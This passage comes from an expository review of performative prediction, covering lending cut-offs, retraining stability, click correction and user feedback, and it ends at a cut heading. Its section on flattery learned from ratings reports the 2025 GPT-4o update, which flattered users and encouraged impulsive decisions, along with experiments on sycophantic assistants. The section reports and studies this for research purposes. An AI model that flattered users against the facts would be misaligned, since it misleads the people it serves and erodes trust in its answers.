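$$0.2p^2 - 0.4p + 0.4 + w(0.4+0.4p)$$

which is lowest at $p = 1-w$ for any $w$ between 0 and 1. Without a penalty, the best forecast is 100%. With a penalty of one third, it is 66.7%, which comes true. With a penalty of 1, it is 0%, and the default rate falls to 40%, the lowest the agency can achieve. But the published forecast is false again, and anyone who lends money because of it may be badly misled.

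A lender that sets interest rates itself can avoid this conflict by predicting how likely each company is to default at each possible rate, and then choosing a rate. The predictions can all be true, and the lender's aims affect only the choice. Kim and Perdomo use the term "performative omnipredictor" for a predictor that supports such choices for many different losses. If the lender later gives more weight to preventing defaults, it doesn't need to train a new predictor.

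Learning such a predictor requires data in which the decisions were random, and even then ordinary fitting may not be enough. For example, a lender might offer two types of loan to two equally common types of company, each suited to a different loan. Within each type, 80% of companies repay the loan that suits them and 20% repay the other. If the lender assigns loans at random, each type of company and each type of loan has a repayment rate of 50%. A logistic regression with one term for company type and another for loan type will then predict 50% for every combination, which gives the lender no reason to prefer either loan.

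Kim and Perdomo's algorithm checks the predictor against a collection of decision rules. One rule might give each company the loan that suits it. Suppose the predicted repayment rate is 50% among companies that happened to get the loan this rule would choose, but 80% of them repaid. The algorithm then corrects the predictor. It also checks the rules that the predictor recommends. Once the predictor passes all these checks, its recommended decisions do almost as well as the best rule in the collection, for every loss the developer included.

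The method leaves the choice of loss to the predictor's user, so a platform that profits from predictable users can still choose squared error. It also covers only outcome performativity, where predictions change outcomes but not the features used to predict them. If companies rearrange their accounts to qualify for a better loan, data from the lender's random trial no longer represent the companies that will apply.

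## Updating a model from data it has shaped

When a lender updates its model, the newest data come from applicants who were already responding to the old version. The lender can keep the model and adjust only the cut-off for approving a loan, or it can refit the whole model. Researchers have proved different guarantees for the two methods. A lender that adjusts the cut-off carefully enough can keep its losses below a chosen limit. One that keeps refitting may reach a model that it has no reason to refit, but that model's losses could still be high.

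### Raising a cut-off in safe steps

*Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats the model as a black box and changes only the cut-off. Suppose a lender automatically approves every applicant whose predicted risk of default is at most $a$, and its staff review the others. The lender wants to limit the share of all applicants who get automatic approval and then default. At $a=0$ nobody gets automatic approval, so this share is zero. Raising $a$ saves the staff work but lets more defaults through. It may also change how applicants behave, for example if they tidy up their accounts to get below the new cut-off.

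The lender therefore starts at zero and raises the cut-off in steps. At each step, it collects a fresh sample of applications under the present cut-off, $a_{\text{old}}$, and moves to the highest $a$ for which

$$\hat R(a_{\text{old}},a) + c + \tau\,(a-a_{\text{old}}) \le r$$

Here $\hat R(a_{\text{old}},a)$ is the loss the cut-off $a$ would have had on the present sample, and $r$ is the limit. The margin $c$ covers sampling error. The last term allows for the applicants' response, where $\tau$ is the most the lender thinks the loss can rise per unit change in the cut-off.

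Suppose the limit is 10%, the sampling margin is two percentage points and $\tau$ is 0.2. Suppose also that the measured loss is always a fifth of the cut-off, because applicants turn out not to respond at all. The lender then takes these steps:

| Step | New cut-off | Measured loss | Sampling margin | Allowance for response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| 2 | 30% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
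| 3 | 35% | 7% | 2% | 1% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 7.5% | 2% | 0.5% |

The last three columns add up to 10% at each step. If applicants had responded to the first step as strongly as the allowance permits, the loss would have risen to 8%. The lender would have seen this in the next sample and kept the cut-off at 20%. When applicants don't respond, the allowance only slows the lender down. The steps get shorter but still approach 40%, the highest cut-off that the limit and the sampling margin permit.

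The lender stops when a step is no longer than $(w-2c)/(2\tau)$, where $w$ is how far below the limit it is willing to end up. If $w$ is five points, the lender continues only after a step longer than 2.5 points, so it stops at 37.5%. This rule also limits the lender to 40 steps, since the cut-off can't go above 100%. Li and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss stays within the limit at every step and ends no more than $w$ below it.

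The proof splits the loss after a step into two parts. One is the loss of the new cut-off on the old data, which exceeds the measured loss by at most $c$ unless the sample is unusually bad. The other is the change due to the applicants' response, which the allowance covers. Because the margin has to hold in every round at once, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 8,400 applications per step for a two-point margin that holds for all 40 possible steps with 90% probability.

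### An assumed limit on people's response

The guarantee holds only if $\tau$ is at least as large as the true effect of the cut-off on the loss, which a lender usually doesn't know. Li and colleagues suggest estimating the effect's likely range from knowledge of the field and choosing a high enough $\tau$. If the true effect in the example were 0.6 instead of 0.2, the first step could raise the loss to 16%. The lender would discover this in the next sample, but the published procedure never lowers the cut-off. It would stop at 20%, well above the limit, so the lender should add a rule for lowering the cut-off.

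A small experiment may not reveal the true effect either, because $\tau$ has to cover every pair of cut-offs. Applicants may ignore automatic approval while it is rare and start paying for advice on how to get it once it is common.

Li and colleagues tested the procedure on records of borrowers with simulated responses. Applicants lowered their predicted risk by 0.3 whenever this got them automatic approval, but doing so did not change whether they fell seriously behind on their debts. The researchers also set the limit at 0.3, used 2,000 samples per round, and allowed a 10% chance of failure. Because they had specified how applicants would respond, they could calculate that an allowance of 1.38 was enough.

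With allowances of 1 and 2, almost every run ended with a loss between 0.218 and 0.3, as intended. The failure rate rose above 10% only when the allowance fell to somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5, so the calculated value was several times larger than necessary. A lender that guesses an allowance somewhat below the calculated value may therefore still be safe, though it can't count on that.

A limit of 0.3 is very loose for a lender. The researchers selected the records so that about 43% of the borrowers fell seriously behind. In the full data only 6.4% did, so a limit of 30% could never have been exceeded there. In a second test, they used the full data, assigned a random loss between 0 and 1 to each borrower who fell seriously behind, and limited the average of the worst tenth of losses to 0.25. This took 10,000 samples per round. The allowance also had to be ten times the effect on individual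 losses, because a response concentrated in the worst tenth changes that tenth's average ten times as much as the overall average.

The simulation had the outcome for every applicant, but a real lender never learns whether the applicants it rejects would have defaulted. Loans can also take a year or more to default, so four steps could take several years. If a recession begins during that time, losses may rise for reasons that the allowance doesn't cover.

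### When retraining settles down

Organisations often retrain a model rather than only changing a cut-off. They fit it again to data that its last version shaped, deploy the result and repeat. For example, the rating agency whose forecasts affect defaults could start by publishing a forecast of 0%. 20% of the companies would then default, so it would publish 20% next. That forecast would lead to 28% defaulting, and a forecast of 28% would lead to 31.2%. The forecasts would approach 33.3%, where the forecast equals the resulting default rate.

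Whether retraining settles down like this depends on how strongly the data respond to the model. Perdomo and colleagues call a distribution map $\varepsilon$-sensitive if, for any two models $\theta$ and $\theta'$,

$$W_1\big(D(\theta),D(\theta')\big)\le \varepsilon\,\|\theta-\theta'\|$$

$W_1$ is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. If the agency raises its forecast by ten percentage points, four more companies in 100 default. This moves 4% of the outcomes from 0 to 1, an average distance of 0.04, while the forecast changes by 0.1, so $\varepsilon$ is $0.04/0.1 = 0.4$.

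Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020 that retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}<1$$

where $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss can change and $\gamma$ is the loss's minimum upward curvature. To see why, take two versions of a model that are a distance $d$ apart. Their data differ by at most $\varepsilon d$, so the slope of the average loss at any point differs by at most $\beta\varepsilon d$ between the two datasets. At the best model for the first dataset, the slope on that dataset is zero, so on the second it is at most $\beta\varepsilon d$. Because the slope changes by at least $\gamma$ per unit, the best model for the second dataset is at most $\beta\varepsilon d/\gamma$ away.

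Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two versions by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If this ratio is below 1, repeated retraining converges to the same point from any starting version. For the agency's squared loss, $\beta$ equals $\gamma$, so the ratio is $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.4, six rounds are enough to reduce the agency's distance from the stable forecast to less than 1% of its initial value, but if $\varepsilon$ is 0.9, it would need 44.

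### Three ways to fail

Feedback can simply be too strong. Suppose a video platform predicts how many minutes visitors will spend on a video, and shows videos with high predictions more prominently. Visitors would watch one particular video for one minute in any case, and each predicted minute adds 1.5 more. Retraining then replaces a prediction $f$ with

$$f_{\text{new}} = 1 + 1.5f$$

Starting from 0, the predictions rise to 1, 2.5, 4.75 and so on, without limit. Real visitors have limited time, so the growth would eventually stop, but the prediction would then depend on how much time they have and hardly at all on the video.

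Retraining can also fail when feedback is weak, if the loss has no curvature. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract example that could describe a navigation service with two equally good roads. If the service sends all drivers down the first road, that road becomes slightly slower than the second. The service retrains on the travel times and sends everyone down the second road, which then becomes slower. It keeps switching all the traffic back and forth, however slight the congestion. Splitting the drivers equally would be stable, but retraining never reaches that split.

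A similar effect occurs when people's response jumps at a threshold, as with the hospital's 25% threshold for calling patients. A model fitted to data from a period with calls gives the high-risk patients a score of 20%, so the calls stop. The next version, fitted to data without calls, gives them 30%, so the calls start again. The hospital would find the model's predictions wrong after every update and might blame the quality of its data.

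Perdomo and colleagues also simulated retraining with records of about 18,000 borrowers, who could adjust three of ten features to look safer. Retraining converged within a few rounds when the borrowers responded weakly and failed to converge when they responded strongly. The researchers then tried moving the model only a small step towards a better fit each round. This also converged when responses were weak, even though none of the response strengths they tested met the theoretical condition that guarantees convergence.

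An organisation can roughly judge whether retraining is settling down by comparing the versions it has already deployed. If each update changes the model less than the one before, it probably is. If the changes grow or keep reversing, further rounds are unlikely to help.

### A part of the outcome that the model does not influence

Strong feedback is not unusual, as the experiment with Google's search results showed. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what retraining does in such cases. The paper assumes that the average outcome for a case with features $x$ is

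$$s(x) + b\,f(x)$$

where $f(x)$ is the deployed prediction and $b$ is the strength of the feedback. The remaining part, $s(x)$, doesn't depend on the model. Hardt calls it the stable signal. For a video, it might reflect quality, while $b\,f(x)$ is the additional viewing that comes from a prominent position.

Hardt then adds a penalty to the squared loss, $k$ times the square of the prediction. Developers often use such a penalty, known as regularization, to prevent overfitting. Here it keeps the feedback under control, because the best prediction on the current data becomes

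$$f_{\text{new}} = \frac{s + b f}{1+k}$$

For the video with a stable signal of one minute and feedback of 1.5, a penalty of 1 is enough to stop the growth:

| Round | Prediction without a penalty | Prediction with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 4.75 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 113 | 1.89 |
| Limit | none | 2 |

In general, retraining converges if $b$ lies between $-(1+k)$ and $1+k$. This agrees with the condition from 2020 because the penalty adds curvature to the loss. Hardt's contribution is to show what retraining converges to. If $b$ is the same for every video, the limit is $s(x)/(1+k-b)$, so the predictions end up proportional to the stable signal, wherever they started.

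A second, better video has a stable signal of three minutes. If the platform starts by predicting ten minutes for the weaker video and none for the better one, the better one overtakes it in the fifth round. In the long run, the platform predicts two minutes for the weaker video and six for the better one. The mix of visitors or videos in the data can vary from round to round without affecting these long-run predictions, as long as every kind of case still appears.

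But the predictions themselves are wrong. When the platform predicts two minutes for the first video, visitors watch it for $1 + 1.5\times 2 = 4$ minutes. At the limit, the average outcome is always $1+k$ times the prediction. The platform can rank videos with this model, but a hospital or a bank that needs accurate probabilities can't use it in the same way.

### Measuring feedback from two updates

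To choose a penalty, a platform needs to know roughly how strong the feedback is. Hardt shows that two updates are enough to calculate it. With the penalty of 1, the prediction for the video rises by 0.5 in the first round and 0.375 in the second. The ratio of the second rise to the first is 0.75, and multiplying it by $1+k$ gives a feedback strength of 1.5. The stable signal can then be calculated from the first update as $0.5\times 2 - 1.5\times 0 = 1$. The platform can do this without randomising anything or waiting for retraining to converge.

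Once it knows both numbers, the platform can also calculate the stable prediction for the original loss without the penalty by solving $f = 1 + 1.5f$, which gives $f = -2$. A prediction of minus two minutes would perfectly match the formula, but watch time cannot be negative. The second video's stable prediction is $-6$, so this model would also rank the better video lower. The unpenalised stable point reverses the ranking whenever $b$ is above 1. Hardt presents the calculation as a way to reach the stable point directly, but a platform should not want to reach it when feedback is strong.

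The calculation also works only if nothing else changes between the two updates. Suppose the video becomes more popular on its own, so that its stable signal rises from 1 to 1.2 minutes. The second update is then 0.475 instead of 0.375, and the estimated feedback is 1.9. Hardt acknowledges that two updates cannot identify the feedback when conditions vary over time. Sampling error can also distort the estimate, especially near the limit, where successive updates are tiny.

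### When feedback differs between cases

The ranking follows the stable signal only if all videos respond equally to promotion. Hardt also analyses feedback that varies with the features, where the limit is $s(x)/(1+k-b(x))$. With a penalty of 1, a video with a stable signal of 1 and feedback of 1.5 ends up at two minutes, while one with a stable signal of 1.5 and feedback of 0.5 ends up at one minute. The platform would rank the worse video higher because its viewers are easier to influence.

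This limits the paper's claim that if 90% of a click is due to the display and 10% to quality, retraining will eventually settle on quality. Retraining could equally settle on whatever people click when it is shown to them. Measuring $b$ separately for different kinds of videos would show how serious the problem is, and Hardt's calculation from two updates works for each kind.

The stable signal also has to be added to the feedback, not multiplied by it. In Ensign and colleagues' model of predictive policing, the crime officers find is the crime rate multiplied by the patrols, so patrols increasingly concentrate in the same areas. Residents' reports, which don't depend on patrols, serve as a stable signal.

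A platform that needs only a ranking can avoid choosing a penalty by rescaling all its predictions by the same factor after each round, so that their overall size stays fixed. Hardt proves that, if feedback is equal for all cases, the predictions come to rank cases by the stable signal however strong the positive feedback is, unless the first predictions are exactly opposite to the signal. If the feedback is nine times as strong as the signal, the error, measured by the angle between the predictions and the signal, shrinks by at least about a tenth per round.

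### Choosing at random among versions

The hospital can't fix its problem with a penalty, because its nurses' response jumps at 25%. It can stop the swings by training on all its past data instead of only the latest. Suppose it starts with a score of 30% for its high-risk patients and updates after equal periods. The nurses phone, 20% return, and the next score is 20%. Then nobody phones, 30% return, and the average over both periods is 25%. The next scores are 23.3%, 25%, 24%, 25% and 24.3%. They settle near 25%, although the nurses still phone in every other period.

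*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* shows that this works far more generally, for algorithms that update a model after each case and have low regret. Regret is the algorithm's total loss minus the loss that the best single model would have had on the same cases. Many standard methods, including retraining on all past data with a strongly convex loss, keep the average regret close to zero in the long run, even if an opponent chooses each case after seeing the current model.

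By the theorem, if an organisation keeps every version such an algorithm produced and picks one at random for each new person, the mixture is approximately stable, meaning that no single model would do noticeably better on the data the mixture induces. The proof requires no assumption about how people respond, because regret bounds already allow for an opponent who reacts to the model, and people who respond to predictions are no worse than such an opponent.

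For $T$ cases, the mixture falls short of stability, on average over the samples, by at most the regret divided by $T$. If the model gives everyone the same probability and the loss is squared error, this average shortfall is at most $(\ln T+1)/T$, or about 0.008 after 1,000 cases. Earlier guarantees for retraining with limited data needed a number of samples that grew exponentially with the number of features.

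Without randomisation, a stable model may not exist, as in the hospital example. Even when one exists, it can be very hard to find. The paper cites a proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that once $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ exceeds 1, finding a stable model belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe has no fast general solution.

The result also covers several firms that retrain on data they all influence, such as competing navigation apps. Earlier work required the squares of the firms' ratios $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ to add up to less than 1. Ten rating agencies with a ratio of 0.4 each would fail this condition because the squares add up to 1.6, although each agency alone would settle quickly. If every agency instead uses an algorithm with low regret, the combined record of their models is stable in the same sense.

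A stable mixture may still be a poor choice. With the hospital's mixture, nurses would phone only about half of the high-risk patients, although phoning all of them would prevent more readmissions. The theorem also assumes that each outcome is known before the next update, which is again a problem for the hospital. Patients with the same features would also get different treatment depending on which version the hospital happened to pick, and the hospital would have to justify this to them.

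### When the world changes too

Retraining is more stable if a share $\alpha_t$ of the data doesn't respond to the model, as in Lee and Zrnic's formula. The 2020 condition then has to hold only for $(1-\alpha_t)\,\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon$.

Suppose half of the platform's data come from visitors who follow links from friends and never see its rankings. They watch the video for $m$ minutes. Retraining now gives

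$$f_{\text{new}} = 0.5\,(1+1.5f) + 0.5\,m$$

The effective feedback is only 0.75, so the predictions converge without any penalty. They approach four minutes if $m$ is one minute and six if $m$ is two, so a one-minute change among these visitors moves the stable prediction by two minutes. The closer the effective feedback is to 1, the more outside changes move the stable prediction.

The stable model then changes as the outside source changes. Lee and Zrnic compare retraining with always deploying the model that is stable at that moment. They prove that the total extra loss from retraining is at most proportional to the sum of two distances: how far the first model is from the stable model at the start, and how far the stable model moves in total afterwards. Retraining catches up if the outside source changes once and then stays the same. If the source keeps changing at random, the extra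 loss can keep growing because each new model fits past conditions.

Their simulation with data on 30,000 credit card customers shows both effects. When the outside group changed at random in each round, retraining did better the faster that group's share of the data shrank. When the group stayed the same, retraining did best if the group made up all the data. A bank with customers who don't react to its scores can expect steadier retraining, provided those customers don't change much for other reasons.

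For the hospital, the flu season is an outside change of this kind. A model fitted only to last winter's admissions will be too pessimistic in spring, whatever effect the phone calls have. Training on all past data smooths out seasonal swings, but it also makes the model slower to adapt to a lasting change, such as a new treatment. Lee and Zrnic's bound suggests checking how fast conditions change before deciding how often to retrain.

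### Language models trained on generated text

The same mathematics applies to language models, which predict the next word or part of a word. Developers train new models partly on text that earlier models wrote. Hardt treats text from a high-quality human source as the stable signal and generated text as the model's own influence.

If a share $q$ of each new training set comes from the latest model and the rest from the human source, each round multiplies the gap between the model's probabilities and the human ones by $q$. With 90% generated text, the gap falls by about half in seven rounds. The gap still shrinks toward zero if the human share declines slowly enough, for example as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. If the human share declines as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the gap never falls below half its original size.

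Developers often keep old training data and add to it. The gap then shrinks much more slowly, because the old generated text stays in the collection. If 10% of the text added in each round is human-written, halving the gap takes about 1,000 times as many rounds as the developer has already completed.

These results assume unlimited data and a model that fits it perfectly. Under Hardt's formula, a model trained on no human text stays exactly as it is, but Shumailov and colleagues found that models trained repeatedly on their own output degenerate. One likely reason is that a finite sample misses some rare words and phrases, and the next model can't learn what is missing. A developer also has to know which text is human. If it can't recognise the generated pages among the new ones it collects, its share of human text may be much smaller than it thinks.

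## Using feedback from users as evidence

Retraining needs a record of outcomes. A hospital eventually learns which patients came back, but a video platform or a chat assistant has no such record of whether a recommendation or an answer was good. Its developers usually rely on users' reactions, such as clicks, watch time, ratings and complaints.

A click is evidence that a title attracted someone, and watch time is evidence that the video held their attention. A rating records what a user thought of an answer just after reading it. A complaint is good evidence of a fault, but only of one the user noticed. Someone who believes a wrong answer about tax law won't complain, so when complaints fall, the answers may have improved or the mistakes may have become harder to spot.

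The model also influences this feedback. It determines what users see, can change what they want or believe, and affects who stays long enough to respond. Developers can use a formula to partly correct for what users saw, but they have no comparable formula for changes in the users.

### Correcting clicks for exposure

Suppose a search page lists item A first and item B second, and 90% of users see A while 40% see B. Of the users who see each item, 10% click A and 12% click B.

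*A Causal Information-Flow Framework* describes a click as the product of two things: whether the user saw the item and whether the item was relevant to them. If seeing an item doesn't depend on its relevance, its click rate is its exposure multiplied by the click rate among people who saw it. Dividing by exposure recovers the second number:

| Item | Users who see it | Users who click | Clicks divided by exposure |
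|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 9% | 10% |
| B | 40% | 4.8% | 12% |

A gets almost twice as many raw clicks as B, but correcting for exposure reverses the order. Developers can get the same effect when training a ranking model by weighting each click by one divided by the item's exposure, a method that *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) describes in detail. In 1,000 searches, A's 90 clicks then count as 100, and B's 48 count as 120.

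The correction makes the estimates noisier. After 1,000 searches, the two-point difference between A and B is about as large as its standard error, and the platform needs about 7,600 searches for an 80% chance of detecting it. If only 1% of users see an item, each click counts 100 times, so a few accidental clicks can push it to the top. Weighting can't correct for items that nobody sees, because they get no clicks.

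The order also depends on the exposure figures, which platforms usually have to estimate. If 50% of users see B instead of 40%, its corrected rate is 9.6%, and A is ahead again. A platform can estimate exposure by randomly swapping the two items. If 10.8% of users click B when it is in first place and 4.8% when it is in second, then first place has 2.25 times the exposure. This ratio is the only exposure figure the platform needs to compare A with B. The experiment on Google and Bing swapped results in a similar way. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's popular page, with the same posts rotated through different ranks.

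The simplest correction assumes that whether people look at an item depends only on its rank. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) notes that researchers have extended it to cover other influences, such as whether an item stands out from the rest of the page. People also often click only one or two results even when many are relevant, so a good result gets fewer clicks when the rest of the page is good too. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025) therefore also divides by the chance that a search leads to any click.

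Even with perfect exposure figures, the platform learns only which item people would click more often if everyone saw both. B may have a misleading title that people regret clicking. The correction also doesn't account for how earlier recommendations may have shaped users' present tastes.

### Engagement and stated preferences

Researchers can ask people whether they value what they click. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this with 806 users of Twitter, now X, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking had chosen for each person, and the researchers added the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

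Twitter users rated the engagement-based tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than the tweets in the chronological feed. They rated the political tweets in the engagement-based feed 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement-based ranking made people spend more time on the platform.

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person said they wanted most. It contained less anger and less hostility between political camps than the engagement-based feed. But this was mostly because it had fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side, while hostility towards the other side was about the same. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement, so a platform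 with millions of posts might do better.

Users' answers may also depend on how they are asked. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants who described their wishes in an interview preferred the resulting feed 48% of the time and the baseline feed 29% of the time. Those who set their preferences manually in a structured form showed no clear preference, choosing the resulting feed 33% of the time and the baseline 28%. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found that feeds based on young adults' stated preferences resembled an engagement-maximising feed even less than a random feed did.

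Watch time partly reflects what a platform offers. *Compass* (2026), a field study with 15 participants, let people say which kinds of video they wanted to see more of. Their feeds then contained more of these videos than a comparison group's feeds, and they spent a larger share of their watch time on them. A platform that had never offered such videos could have learned little from watch time about whether people wanted them.

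A platform can ask people what they want without losing engagement. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports a test on 5.1% of a short-video platform's main traffic, in which a model trained partly on questionnaire answers increased both watch time and reported satisfaction. But the test lasted only seven days, and it used questionnaires like those used in training to measure satisfaction.

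A longer experiment found that time spent and reported experience can move in opposite directions. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives for six months. The alternatives favoured constructive posts, posts that appeal across party lines, or reliable news. Time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day, while time on Facebook and Reddit fell by 0.37 and 0.2 minutes. But an index of how people rated their experiences on social media fell by 0.038 standard deviations. These effects are small, but looking only at time on X would have suggested that users preferred the new feeds.

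### When the users change or leave

A feed can change people's opinions and habits, in which case their later feedback partly reflects the feed's influence. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active users in the United States to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement, moved political opinions in a conservative direction, and made users more likely to follow conservative activists.

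Switching the algorithm off had little effect on people's views or on whom they followed, according to Nature Asia's summary of the study. This makes sense if people keep following the accounts they found through the algorithm, because those accounts' posts still appear in a chronological feed. A platform that tested its algorithm only by turning it off for existing users could wrongly conclude that it had never influenced them.

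Users who dislike a product may leave, which raises the average rating. Suppose 60 users rate a service 8 out of 10 and 40 rate it 4, for an average of 6.4. If half of the dissatisfied users leave, the average rises to 7, though nobody has become more satisfied.

A platform can avoid this mistake by measuring whether users leave. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) did this in an experiment on Wantedly Visit, a job-matching platform, comparing recommendations meant to maximize matches with recommendations meant to keep users from leaving. It also checked whether companies left.

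Users who stay may not answer surveys either. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes a news service whose weekly surveys got very few responses, although each question was short. Suppose 22% of users answer a survey and 80% of those who answer are satisfied. Based on the survey alone, the share of all users who are satisfied could be anywhere from 18%, if everyone who didn't answer is dissatisfied, to 96%, if they are all satisfied.

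### Flattery learned from ratings

Chat assistants learn from ratings more directly than most products do. In reinforcement learning, a common form of training, a developer scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If users give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, the model can learn to agree too much, which researchers call sycophancy.

This appears to have happened to OpenAI in April 2025. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. Among other changes, the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

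Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch process and went ahead because of the positive results. The rollout finished on 25 April. Two days later, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

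OpenAI's user trial of the GPT-4o update was a weak check because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings that had helped train the model. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will score well in both training and the trial. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to block launches over behavioural problems even when user trials look good. Because the update combined several changes, OpenAI's account does not show how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy.

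Controlled experiments confirm that people can prefer flattering answers that serve them badly. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. Across the experiments, people rated the flattering answers 9–15% higher in quality and their own likelihood of returning to the AI about 13% higher. They were also more convinced that they were right and 10–28% less willing to repair the relationship.

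The comparison was with an AI that disapproved, so some of the difference may come from a dislike of criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) also used a neutral AI that presented several perspectives. For three weeks, 1,364 people discussed personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or with none. Users of the flattering AI found the conversations more helpful than users of the neutral one did, but were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one.

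Other results suggest that people like flattery only up to a point. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one language model different instructions and tested whether it kept its correct answers when a simulated user repeatedly challenged them. It finished with the right answer 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% when told to flatter. When 200 people discussed policy questions with these versions, they gave the accurate one the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction, but they did not rate the flattering version significantly higher than the ordinary one.

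These ratings came from different conversations than the accuracy scores, so people weren't knowingly choosing wrong answers. The instructions changed the model's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so an accurate assistant might earn better ratings by disagreeing more warmly.

In Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 participants worked on economic and social decisions, some after discussing them with an ordinary AI or an especially flattering one. People found the flattering AI less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found a similar pattern when participants judged answers about personal and work conflicts. Moderate validation increased trust compared with criticism, but strong flattery reduced it.

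Together, the experiments suggest that a model trained on ratings may settle at the level of flattery people like best rather than become ever more flattering. That level can still involve more agreement than the facts justify. It probably depends on the subject, since people preferred flattery most clearly in conversations about their own lives.

### The same model with different users

A model's reliability in practice also depends on how people use its advice. Some follow it when it is wrong (over-reliance), and others ignore it when it is right (under-reliance).

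*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7% of the images correctly, and very experienced ones 82.3%. When it was wrong, these figures fell to 19.8% and 45.5%.

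These numbers imply that the two groups would get quite different results from the same system:

| Suggestions that are right | Inexperienced radiologists correct | Very experienced radiologists correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 79.7% | 82.3% |
| 90% | 73.7% | 78.6% |
| 70% | 61.7% | 71.3% |

The gap grows from under three points to almost ten as the system gets worse. The calculation assumes that people respond to each suggestion the same way no matter how often the system is wrong. But they may check less carefully when the system rarely makes mistakes.

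A 2026 simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, also found that training protects against over-reliance. On written breast-imaging cases, the more senior radiology residents had about 91% lower odds of being misled. The study included only 20 residents, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

Experts can also fail to benefit from a good model. In a 2024 trial that *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises, 50 doctors worked on written cases. Those with access to a language model scored a median of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors may have rejected good advice or asked the model unhelpful questions, and the scores alone can't show which.

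A more recent trial had better results. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported that 6.5% of the model's responses contained clinically significant fabrications. The cardiologists usually noticed the fabrications, and their assessments had fewer errors overall when they used the model. The same model might do worse with doctors who know too little cardiology to spot the fabrications.

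Showing the model's reasons is not a dependable remedy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that explanations sometimes make people trust wrong recommendations more. Training users may work better, since *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that language models help doctors more when the doctors also learn to use them.

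Over-reliance makes acceptance a poor measure of quality. If a hospital counts how often its staff accept an AI's suggestions, the highest acceptance rates may come from the people least able to recognise a mistake. The hospital can learn more by recording each person's judgement before they see the advice. Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants which way they were leaning, then had some of them talk to an AI and gave others no AI. Ordinary AI advice improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer, even though the AI favoured arguments for what people already thought.

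### Checks that depend less on the model

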